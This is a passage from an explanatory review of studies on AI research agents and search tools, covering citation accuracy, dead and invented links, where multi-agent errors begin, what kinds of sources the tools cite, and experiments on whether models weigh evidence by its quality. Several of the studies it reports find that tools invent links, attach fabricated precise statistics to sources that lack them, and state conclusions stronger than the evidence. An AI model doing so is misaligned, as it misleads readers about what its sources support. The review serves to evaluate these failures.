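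The other six measures cover one-sided answers, overconfident answers, relevant statements, uncited sources, statements that no listed source supports, and the share of sources that the answer needs. The results for the five deep research tools show why citation accuracy alone isn't enough.

| Tool | Citations that are accurate | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
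| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |

YouChat's citations were nearly as accurate as GPT-5's, but its share of unsupported statements was six times as high. All five tools also gave one-sided answers to most debate questions, from 55% for GPT-5 to 95% for Copilot.

Some of these numbers may be unreliable. The paper summarises citation accuracy as 40–80%, but GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored only 31.4%, and Gemini's score is 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the table. Perplexity's two figures are also hard to reconcile. It gave about six citations per answer, so 58% accuracy means three or four accurate ones, but a 97.5% unsupported rate means that fewer than one relevant statement per answer had any support. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the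 accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant.

The judge's verdicts also had a correlation of only 0.62 with people's on 100 checks, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. They left out the roughly 15% of pages that their software couldn't read, so dead links don't lower a tool's citation accuracy in their audit, though they do lower a model's link score in the PwC audit.

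### Links that lead nowhere

A link can fail because the page has disappeared or because it never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch distinguished these cases by looking up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed a link as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as hallucinated, meaning invented, if it had none.

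One audit checked about 23,000 links from ten systems released in 2024 and 2025. Between 5% and 18.5% of each system's links were dead, and between 3% and 13.3% were invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rates of both and also gave the most links, at 113 per query.

Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Gemini's agent accounts for the entire difference. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, less than most of the search models, and most of its dead links were to real pages that had gone offline. For four of OpenAI's search models, none of the dead links appeared in the archive. This would be expected if those models sometimes write addresses from memory, although each gave only 300 to 400 links.

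Rao and colleagues checked another 168,021 links from three newer models, which answered expert questions in 32 fields. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst in healthcare and medicine, where 17.4% of its links were dead.

They describe their estimates of invented links as lower bounds, but the method can overcount as well as undercount. A real page that the archive never saved will be counted as invented once it goes offline. An invented address will be missed if the site sends visitors to a general page instead of showing an error message.

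More recent models seem to invent fewer links. Amani and colleagues used the same categories and found that 1–2% of cited links were invented, both in the donated chats and in tests of models released in 2026. These were chatbot answers with a handful of citations each, so the result updates the earlier figures for ordinary search but not for long research reports. Working links to pages that lack the claimed fact are much more common than dead links, which software can find and correct.

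### Where the mistakes begin

Auditing a finished report shows how many failures it contains but not what caused them. Hirsch and colleagues traced failures back through three open-source research systems on 20 tasks. They compared each sentence that needed a citation and lacked adequate support with the material the last agent had received. If the sentence matched that material and carried the right citations, they moved back to the agent that had supplied the material, and continued until they found the fault.

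In Nvidia's AI-Q system, one agent writes the outline and another, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors. About 31% of all errors were hallucinations, where an agent wrote something that its material didn't support. In the rest, the system had some basis for the claim but didn't cite it properly, because an agent dropped a citation, kept only some of the ones it needed, or relied on a note that had none.

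By contrast, 95% of the errors from TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached a fabricated, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues think the model's ability matters more here than the system's design, but they didn't test the same system with different models.

The tracing method is somewhat biased towards attributing errors to the orchestrator, because it starts from the finished report and stops at the first fault it finds. If a researcher agent distorts a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error. When Hirsch and colleagues tested each of AI-Q's agents separately, the researcher agent made mistakes in 70.8% of the sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%.

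Agents that handled one document at a time made far fewer mistakes. In a third system, MS-Agent, the agent that summarised single pages made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences. The equivalent agent in AI-Q, which summarised all the pages from a search together, made mistakes in 62.0%. This fits the overload explanation for the search-depth results, since the mistakes seem to start when an agent has to combine sources.

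Hirsch and colleagues then tried giving AI-Q's orchestrator exact excerpts from single pages instead of the researcher agent's notes. The share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% over 50 tasks. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information worked equally well. But each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so gains of about five points could be due to chance.

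An agent also needs to see enough of each page. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested this with a small model that runs on a laptop. The model wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions, using the first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of each source. Going from 400 to 1,500 characters raised the share of supported claims from 0.45 to 0.58, and most of the gain came from the increase to 800 characters. A second judge, built on a different model, found a similar rise, from 0.44 to 0.61.

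Search quality made no difference to support once the model could see 1,500 characters of each source. Chaganti also gave the model the papers that human researchers had cited on each question, and support again reached 0.58. The better sources increased the share of relevant papers that the model cited, but showing it more of each source did not.

The test covers a narrow range. Even 1,500 characters is only about 250 words, and 42% of cited claims still lacked support at that length. A paper usually opens with its title and abstract, so the benefit may come from reading past the abstract rather than from length itself. A larger model might behave differently. The result is compatible with the search-depth test because reading more of each page is different from collecting more pages.

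Much newer commercial models also read little of the pages they cite. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited. For the rest, it relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which is within the range where additional text helped Chaganti's model most. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the documents it cited. Each model wrote about two thirds of its reports without opening any pages.

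Singha Roy and colleagues then gave each model the full text of the documents it had cited. The share of conclusions that were materially stronger than the evidence fell from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet. This suggests that reading more of each source helps large models too, although it measures overstatement rather than citation accuracy.

### Why one benchmark reports much higher accuracy

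*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best-known tests of research agents, with 100 tasks written by experts. Most of the systems tested had a citation accuracy of 78–94%, although three Perplexity search models scored between 39% and 74%. Perplexity's deep research agent scored 90% on this test but 58% in the *DeepTRACE* audit, and Gemini's scored 81% and 50%. The companies may have changed their products between the two tests, but the methods also differ in ways that favour higher scores on *DeepResearch Bench*.

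The audits differ most in which claims they count. Du and colleagues judge only statements that come with a link, so a sentence without a citation can't lower the score. Hirsch and colleagues calculated both kinds of score for AI-Q on 50 of the same benchmark's tasks, and the two differed by 23 points. AI-Q scored 87.6% on citation precision, which measures whether the citations given are good, and 64.5% on citation recall, which measures whether the sentences that need support have it.

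*DREAM* (2026) reports an extreme case of missing citations. An open-source agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 led its group on factual accuracy and writing quality but scored under 5 out of 100 on citation integrity because it rarely cited sources for its claims. A measure that checks only the citations provided could still give that agent a high score.

Du and colleagues also merge statements that repeat the same fact from the same page, so a repeated error counts once. Their judge checks whether the page gives enough evidence for the statement. The PwC audit checks individual numbers and dates, and it treats a link as a citation for earlier sentences in the passage as well. Its agents were also told to do at least a minimum amount of searching, which may itself lower accuracy.

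The benchmark may also be lenient about dead links. Rao and colleagues found that 18.5% of Gemini's links in the benchmark's stored reports were dead, which leaves 81.5% working. Du and colleagues had reported a citation accuracy of 81.4%, so if dead links had counted as failures, nearly every working link would have had to support its statement. It's more likely that the benchmark left some unreadable pages out of the count, or that some links had died since the original test.

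| Audit | What the percentage is a share of | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Statements with a link, after merging repeats | 78–94% for most systems |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations to pages that the software could read | 50–79% for deep research tools |
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited sentences, including earlier ones that share a link | 39–77% for commercial models |
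| Hirsch and colleagues | All sentences that need a citation | 7–59% for open-source systems (20 tasks) |
| Amani and colleagues | All claims in a chatbot's answer | 30–46%, counting only the citation next to the claim |

None of these figures is the single correct error rate, because they measure different things. The first three rows show how likely a particular link is to back up its sentence, while the last two, where the numbers are lower, show how much of a report a reader could verify from its citations.

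### Results for the newest models

The latest benchmarks don't yet settle whether support has improved. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine research systems in November 2026, including ChatGPT's deep research with GPT-6. It scores evidence by rating each report against a list of criteria and by comparing pairs of reports, and it checks only selected claims against the sources. A score of 80 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the claims have support, so the results can't update the 39–77% from the PwC audit. *DRBench Pro* (November 2026) warns that comparisons between benchmarks have to allow for different settings, model versions and definitions.

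The 39–77% range and the search-depth results therefore describe models from early 2026 and before. GPT-6 may well do better, but newer models don't always cite more accurately. In the PwC audit, Claude Sonnet improved from 52% to 59% between versions 4.5 and 4.6, while Claude Opus fell from 77% to 54%. GPT-5.4 scored 48%, down from 59% for GPT-5.2.

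## Audits of which sources AI research tools cite

A report's claims can all match the sources it cites even when those sources are weak, so other audits look at what kinds of pages the tools cite. Researchers ask a tool many questions, collect the links in its answers and sort them into types such as journals, government sites, news and company sites. They usually sort by web domain because tens of thousands of pages are too many to read. Most of this work covers chatbots and AI search engines, and only a few small studies cover research agents.

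### The overall mix

In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear with Google's search results. In June and July 2026, they asked 20 English questions about mental health, repeated each one several times, and collected about 11,000 citations. Software sorted the citations by domain, and its classifications closely matched those of human coders.

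Government sites and commercial health publishers such as WebMD each received 22.6% of the citations, and academic sources received 21.6%. Social media and video sites received 3.0% and news sites 0.7%. For questions about medication, the commercial share rose to 33.7%. These totals reflect ChatGPT more than the other two tools, because it supplied about 59% of the citations and some of its answers had very long lists of links.

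The mix of sources a tool cites depends heavily on the questions it is asked and the part of the web it searches. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) sorted 159,423 citations into seven types. About 69% went to news media, industry portals, and social media and independent creators.

Each source type's share of citations also depends on how researchers define the categories. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, reports that government sites received 33% of the citations to the 25 most-cited domains. Nearly half of those government citations went to PubMed Central and PubMed, which the US government runs but which hold journal articles and abstracts. Nguyen and colleagues count both sites as academic. Doing that here would cut the government share to about 18% and roughly double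 the academic share.

### Company pages

No published audit appears to have measured how often AI tools cite vendor or marketing pages for statistics. The nearest evidence is in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), for which Chen and Koudas sent commercial questions to three AI search engines every day for 90 days, ending in September 2026. One set of questions was about home internet in the US and the other was about software for architecture, engineering and construction firms. Two other audits, one of them *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026), counted company sites among citations on different subjects.

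| Audit | Questions | Citations to company or brand sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Koudas | US home internet | ChatGPT 64.3%, Gemini 16.8%, Perplexity 6.8% |
| Chen and Koudas | Specialist business software | About half for each engine |
| *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* | Brands, in 12 languages | 17.6% |
| *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* | Chinese-language questions | 12.9% |

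Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT's search ranked two pages equally, a company's own page had 1.7 times the odds of being cited. They used small, cheap models, and Perplexity cited no sources in 96% of its answers about home internet.

These percentages show which kinds of site the tools cite, but not how often a source is weak evidence for the claim it supports. For example, a broadband company's website is the best source for its own prices but a poor one for the claim that its customers are happier. The counts also miss vendor figures repeated on other sites, because an audit by domain records a figure repeated in a trade magazine as coming from a news source. A sound audit would sample the statistics in AI reports, trace each one to the organisation that produced it, and record whether that organisation profits from the result.

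### Sites where anyone can publish

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) put 120 questions to ten AI search platforms, six of them Chinese, in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. Some platforms relied heavily on a few sites. The 20 most-cited domains received 70.8% of the citations from Wenxin, Baidu's chatbot, compared with 20.5% of DeepSeek's. Wenxin also gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu-owned sites, 13.7 times their share on other platforms.

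On average, ordinary users could publish on 8.2 of the ten domains an AI platform cited most, and on 12.7 of its top 20. Reddit, YouTube and the Chinese publishing site Baijiahao were among the most cited. Liu and colleagues tested 22 publishing sites linked to popular domains and found that 15 had low or medium barriers for new accounts.

This means that a familiar domain is poor evidence that anyone checked the page. It doesn't mean that ordinary users wrote most of the cited pages, because the researchers checked whether a domain accepts posts from the public, and universities and health agencies post on YouTube too. The questions also suited such sources, since a quarter asked for product recommendations and another quarter for experiences and opinions.

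### Pages that AI wrote

AI tools also cite AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos submitted 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI tools, which cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers' software could read 19,154 of these pages, and the detector Pangram labelled 3,056 of those (16%) as AI-written. Later in the paper, Allaham and Diakopoulos describe this share as "approximately one in five", but 16% is closer to one in six.

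Copilot had the highest share of AI-written pages at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. The researchers describe these as shares of all the pages each tool cited, including unreadable ones. Counting the unreadable pages lowers the shares, so they can't be compared directly with the overall 16%.

How far to trust the 16% depends on how often the detector is wrong. Pangram correctly classified 200 human texts from before ChatGPT, and it caught all 200 texts that the researchers had generated with newer models. It did worse on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-written, where it missed 31%. (If people wrote some of those articles, it missed fewer.)

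If p is the true share of AI-written pages, and a detector catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of human-written pages, the measured share is sp + f(1 − p). With s at 0.69 and f at zero, a measured share of 16% implies a true share of about 23%. A detector that made no mistakes on 200 human texts could still have a false positive rate (f) of about 1.5%, which would lower the estimate to 21%. If the detector had that false positive rate but caught every AI-written page, the estimate would be 15%.

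The results for individual sites also suggest that false positives are rare. Pangram flagged 15 of 1,180 Wikipedia pages, or 1.3%. It flagged all 62 pages from one environmental site and all 28 from Factually, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool".

A verdict on a single page is less reliable. A person may have written the page and used AI to tidy the grammar, and the test on human texts included no marketing or government pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos found no disclosure of AI use on the 200 flagged pages they checked, so they could not confirm those verdicts.

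An AI-written page can be accurate, but it probably contains no new data, so an agent that cites one is likely to be further from the original evidence. Blocking the 35 domains with the most flagged pages would help only a little, because they accounted for a quarter of all flagged pages.

### Comparison with ordinary search and human writers

Ordinary search results contain weak sources too. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews with the top five ordinary results for 3,611 health questions searched in September 2026. The overviews cited fewer than half of those results. Their sources included more commercial publishers and fewer government and academic health sites. They also scored lower on four of six credibility criteria, such as whether a page discloses its funding, but the differences were small, at most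 0.19 standard deviations.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which covered 19 subject categories, found that ordinary search returned sources that were more credible than those in AI Overviews among the first three links, but less credible among the first ten and across the whole page. Agnoli and colleagues may have found ordinary search slightly ahead because they counted only the first five links.

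In every category, AI Overviews also cited user-generated sites less often than Google's first page did. In science, these sites supplied 56% of the first-page links and 15% of the overviews' references. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found AI search less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational institutions, but not significantly more likely to cite plainly bad sites, such as those with security threats. Overall, these studies don't show that AI search cites worse sources than ordinary search does.

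The closest comparison with human writers is *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), which examined 1,000 articles each from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. The share of academic sources was 2.7 times as high in Wikipedia as in Grokipedia, while the share of user-generated content was 4.9 times as high in Grokipedia.

*What did Elon change?* (2025) looked at the 100 domains cited most often in Grokipedia and in Wikipedia, and found that Grokipedia cited more academic sources and more user-generated ones. Both findings could be true if Wikipedia's editors spread their academic citations over many publishers outside the top 100. Neither study shows how a research agent compares with an expert reviewing the same literature.

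### Research agents, preprints and changing references

The few studies of research agents suggest that these agents rely heavily on secondary sources. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) found that Google's and OpenAI's agents drew mostly on survey papers and summaries rather than original work, and that both cited social media. In *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), Gemini's agent used 3–8 review articles and 5–10 non-academic pages per run, although the prompt ruled out both.

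The most detailed study covers Ai2 Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI that searches scholarly papers. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025) asked it ten questions about research evaluation and related topics, such as how well the h-index measures a researcher's impact. They asked the questions on 29 October 2025 and again on 2 November.

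Asta cited about as many papers the second time (273, compared with 262), but many were different. The share of the first report's references that appeared again ranged from 34.2% (13 of 38) for one question to 95.5% (21 of 22) for another. Ten questions from one field are too few to give a general rate, and the researchers didn't judge whether the new references were better or worse.

ChatGPT's citations were even less stable when Chen and Koudas repeated their home internet questions on the same day. Of the pages cited in either of two runs, 15% appeared in both, compared with 24% and 78% for the two Asta questions. A user who repeats a question to check an answer may therefore get the same claim with new references. These can look like independent confirmation even if they rest on the same root evidence as the old ones.

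Asta cites the preprint server arXiv more than any journal. ArXiv received about 160,000 of the roughly 4 million citations in the tool's usage data, or 4%. Some of those papers will also have appeared in journals, so the share that never passed peer review is probably lower. The share of preprints is less clear for general tools. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, put all academic sources in one category.

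Monthly preprint submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education. Research agents therefore have more unreviewed papers to find, but these audits don't show whether the agents now cite them more often.

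### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers whose findings are no longer considered reliable, for instance because of serious errors or misconduct. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. Ten were the most-cited retracted papers on the website Retraction Watch, and five were recent retractions. The researchers gave each tool a paper's keywords, asked for an overview and relevant articles, and checked whether it named the retracted paper without a warning.

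Copilot failed on 2 of the 15 papers, and Gemini and both versions of ChatGPT each failed on 3. Claude, Perplexity, ScienceOS and Consensus each failed on 6, and SciSpace on 8. The three tools built for research (ScienceOS, Consensus and SciSpace) failed in 20 of 45 cases (44%), compared with 23 of 90 (26%) for the general ones.

Part of that gap may arise because a tool that finds more papers on a topic is more likely to include the retracted one. But the research tools also did badly when asked directly. ChatGPT 5 completed all five tasks correctly for 8 of the papers, including saying whether and why the paper had been retracted, while none of the research tools did so for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of the research tools depend on databases that are not regularly updated.

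These rates don't measure how many of an ordinary AI report's references are retracted papers, because the researchers chose search terms that would lead to one. The tests also used free versions from mid-2025. *MIT Technology Review* had found a similar problem that June with questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to an excerpt on beSpacific. Elicit referenced 5 of them, Perplexity 11, and Ai2 ScholarQA, which later became part of Asta, 17. Retracted papers should be among the easiest weak sources to catch, since software can compare a reference list with public records of retractions.

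### Source type, quality and reliance

AI answers that cite more credible sources aren't necessarily better. In a test by Agnoli and colleagues, a language model graded answers to health questions using criteria physicians had written for each question. AI Overviews scored slightly higher when their sources did well on one credibility checklist (a correlation of 0.10) and slightly lower when they did well on another (−0.05). Overviews with no citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations.

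One possible explanation is that the model answers mostly from what it learned in training and attaches suitable pages afterwards. The researchers couldn't test this, but it is consistent with a finding by Chen and Koudas. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question hadn't mentioned, none of the pages it cited named that brand. Readers may therefore learn little from a list of citations about where an answer came from.

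Quality also varies within a single domain. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) found that YouTube was the most-cited domain in Google's AI Overviews on health in the US. An audit that classifies sources by domain would give a hospital's lecture and a supplement seller's advert the same label if both were on YouTube. Telling them apart requires examining each source, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that follows a claim through its citation and source passage to the reliability of the source. Counting citations also can't show whether a model gave more weight to the better sources it found. Testing that requires experiments that control what the model reads.

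## Experiments on whether models weigh evidence by its quality

Researchers test how a model weighs evidence by showing it several sources that disagree, changing one feature of one source, and checking whether the model's answer changes. A model that weighs evidence by quality should change its answer when the evidence gets better or worse, but not when someone merely repeats a claim or writes it up more impressively.

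Wan and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They gave five models, including GPT-4, paragraphs that supported different answers to yes-or-no questions, and studied how a paragraph's relevance and style affected the models' answers. When the models read a paragraph on its own, they couldn't describe how convincing it was. More recent models can criticise a source in detail, so researchers now mostly study whether the criticism changes the answer.

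### An impossible statistic among four sources

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) ran over a million trials on six models: GPT-5.4, three versions of Claude, and two open models (Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1). In each trial, the model reads an invented workplace chat in which four sources estimate the same number, then gives its own best estimate. In the venture capital version, the number is the share of a company's customers who stay. A senior partner offers a gut feeling, a colleague passes on figures from a bank and from one of the company's customers, and an analyst reports the result of a statistical model. In the other two versions, the number is the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease.

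The researchers wrote the analyst's message in six ways:

- a bare claim
- a suitable method, with no statistics
- the same method with plausible statistics
- the same method with impossible statistics
- technical jargon that doesn't suit the task, with no statistics
- the same jargon with statistics that report a good fit

They also varied how many of the other sources agreed with the analyst. To measure how far the model follows the analyst, they use the Source Preference Index:

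index = (model's estimate − consensus) / (analyst's value − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other sources' values. An index of 0 means the model matched the consensus, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. In one trial, the others averaged about 82%, the analyst said 49%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52–55%. Using 55%, the index is (55 − 82) / (49 − 82) = −27 / −33, or 0.82. The model moved this far toward the analyst's figure even though it called the analyst's confidence interval "suspicious" in its reasoning.

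The analyst with impossible statistics reports 75% retention across 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. Suspicion was justified, because that interval is far too narrow for the sample. A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely a sample estimates a number. For a share p measured on n accounts, it extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p. Here that is 1.7 points, so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of about 3.5 points. The reported interval is 0.06 points wide, which would take about 8 million accounts.

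The flaws in the other two versions are harder to spot. The marketing analyst ran an experiment in 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003. There are 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a test that compares the actual split with every possible one can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. But the analyst never mentions using that kind of test, so spotting the flaw requires assuming it was used. The health analyst reports a correlation of 0.97, when noise in the measurements should keep it below about 0.75.

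Pradhan and Goley first checked whether the models could find these flaws when they reviewed the analyst's claim on its own. Every model criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the actual flaw. The models named the impossible interval in 95–100% of reviews. Five models named the excessive correlation in 75–97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 named it in only 20%. No model named the p-value problem in more than 23% of reviews.

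In the chats, the same models gave the impossible statistics much of the weight they gave valid ones. When the other three sources all disagreed with the analyst, a suitable method alone moved the estimate most of the way towards the analyst's figure. Valid statistics moved it further, and impossible statistics had about 74% of that additional effect. For example, if the index were 0.50 with the method alone and 0.60 with valid statistics, it would be about 0.57 with impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics should add nothing. Unsuitable jargon had almost no effect, so the models aren't swayed by just any technical language.

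The 74% is an average over all three versions, and it hides an important difference between them. The researchers also calculated the analyst's share of the total influence on the estimates, where 25% would mean that all four sources counted equally. These are the shares in the venture capital version, where the flaw is easiest to see:

| Model | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
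|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |

For the first three models, impossible statistics added almost nothing, which the researchers consider rational. In the marketing and health versions, impossible statistics gave the analyst at least as much influence as valid ones in every model. The marketing result may only show that the models didn't recognise the flaw, since they rarely found it when they reviewed the claim alone. The health version is better evidence that models fail to act on flaws they can detect, because five of the six usually found that flaw when they reviewed the claim alone. These shares average over all the chats, including those where other sources agreed with the analyst, so they can't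 be compared directly with the 74%.

The models' written reasoning shows the same gap. The three Claude models questioned the impossible interval in 15–29% of the venture capital chats, and in 48–77% of those cases they endorsed the analyst anyway. In one trial, OLMo suggested that the figure might come from "p-hacking" (trying analyses until one gives a striking result) and then adopted that exact figure. Endorsing the analyst despite such doubts can be reasonable, because the interval could be a typing error and the analyst is the only source who describes any data.

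Disclosing a conflict of interest changed the index by only 0.018 on average, while adding a method and valid statistics to the analyst's bare claim changed it by 0.445. The disclosures were fairly subtle, such as a remark that an advertising agency had used its results to pitch for more work. But a research agent reading a vendor's survey may not get a clearer warning.

The researchers also used probes, which are simple classifiers, to test whether the internal activity of the two open models contained particular pieces of information. They trained each probe on one version of the chat and tested it on another, scoring it from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Probes for whether a method was suitable scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes for whether numbers were valid scored 0.87 and 0.88 when the models read the claim alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 in the chats, which contained four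 sources. These low scores don't prove that the models had lost the information, because a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

### Whether instructions to check the numbers help

Pradhan and Goley then added a general instruction to think critically, which made little difference. They also tried a statistical instruction to verify that each source's figures were consistent, and a checklist of flaws to look for, such as an interval too narrow for the sample. They conclude that prompting produces "blanket skepticism", because models that relied less on impossible figures also relied less on valid ones.

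Their own results are more encouraging than that. If a model distinguishes valid figures from impossible ones, its index should be higher for the valid ones, so the useful measure is the gap between the two index values. The table shows this gap, calculated from their results.

| Model | Gap with no instruction | Gap with statistical instruction | Gap with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
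| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The checklist widened the gap in all six models, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. GPT-5.4 came close to the desired result, as its index for impossible figures fell from 0.48 to 0.26 while its index for valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. Opus's index for impossible figures fell further, by 0.39, but its index for valid ones also fell by 0.18.

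Still, a checklist like this is unlikely to solve the problem. With it, Qwen and OLMo relied more on impossible figures, though their reliance on valid figures rose further. The checklist also lists the exact kinds of flaw the researchers had planted, which a real user wouldn't know in advance. The statistical instruction is more realistic, but Opus was the only model it clearly helped. The researchers give no margins of error for these changes, so the smaller ones may be due to chance.

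### Credible sources against repeated claims

A model can also judge evidence by who provides it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested this on 13 open models, using invented facts so that the models couldn't rely on their training. Each model saw two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables gave different values for one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between them.

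The researchers first recorded the probability the model gave each answer when no sources were named. They then named a source for each table and measured the change. If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources and 62% when a government agency backs A and a newspaper backs B, its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. The researchers repeated every question with the tables in the opposite order, because models often favour an option because of its position.

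The models largely agreed on a ranking, with government agencies at the top, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

Repeating a claim could overturn this ranking, even though a copy adds no evidence. Schuster and colleagues paired a government agency's claim with a conflicting claim from social media users, which they presented in three ways.

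| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| One table, with two users named as its sources | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |

Repeating the text had a large effect, whereas the number of people behind the claim made little difference. When the table appeared twice, every model switched to the social media claim, even if the same user had supplied both copies. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

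The researchers then trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to ignore repetition. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a "teacher" and adjusted a second copy, the "student", to minimise this quantity:

0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student if its answer changes when a table appears twice. The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repeating a social media claim that conflicted with a government one from 33.2 points to 7.2. When the repeated claim had no named source, the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the student kept 72.5% of the teacher's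 original preference for the government. The training examples included only newspapers and individuals, so the student learned something more general than a rule about those sources.

This remedy is far from ready for a research agent. The researchers tested it on one small model, with exact copies of neat tables and without step-by-step reasoning. Copies on the web are usually reworded, which doesn't remove the problem. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naphade in which several paraphrased documents for one argument could outweigh more varied support. A model also needs to become more confident when sources are independent, but the tables didn't indicate whether one user had copied the other.

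### Differences between real news sites

Models need only general knowledge to prefer a government agency to an anonymous account. They do much worse at telling a good news site from a bad one, which is harder. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models, up to GPT-5, in nearly 670,000 trials with 132 real news sites. They asked the model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a certain site gave a different figure, and asked again. A model that takes reliability into account should change its answer more when the site is more reliable.

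A site's reliability was hardly related to the size of the change, with a correlation of 0.03 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with the site's popularity was also small but about twice as high, at 0.07. This fits the preference for large newspapers and popular accounts that Schuster and colleagues found. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures, but no better at distinguishing between sites.

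The test may understate how well models can judge sources. In 48% of the trials the model kept its first answer, which limits how strongly changes in the answers can correlate with any other measure. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site before answering again, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with established reliability scores. The changes in the answers then correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings, but still only at 0.09 with the established scores. Asking for ratings first therefore made the models' answers depend more on their ratings, though those ratings were often wrong.

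### When the only source is a bad one

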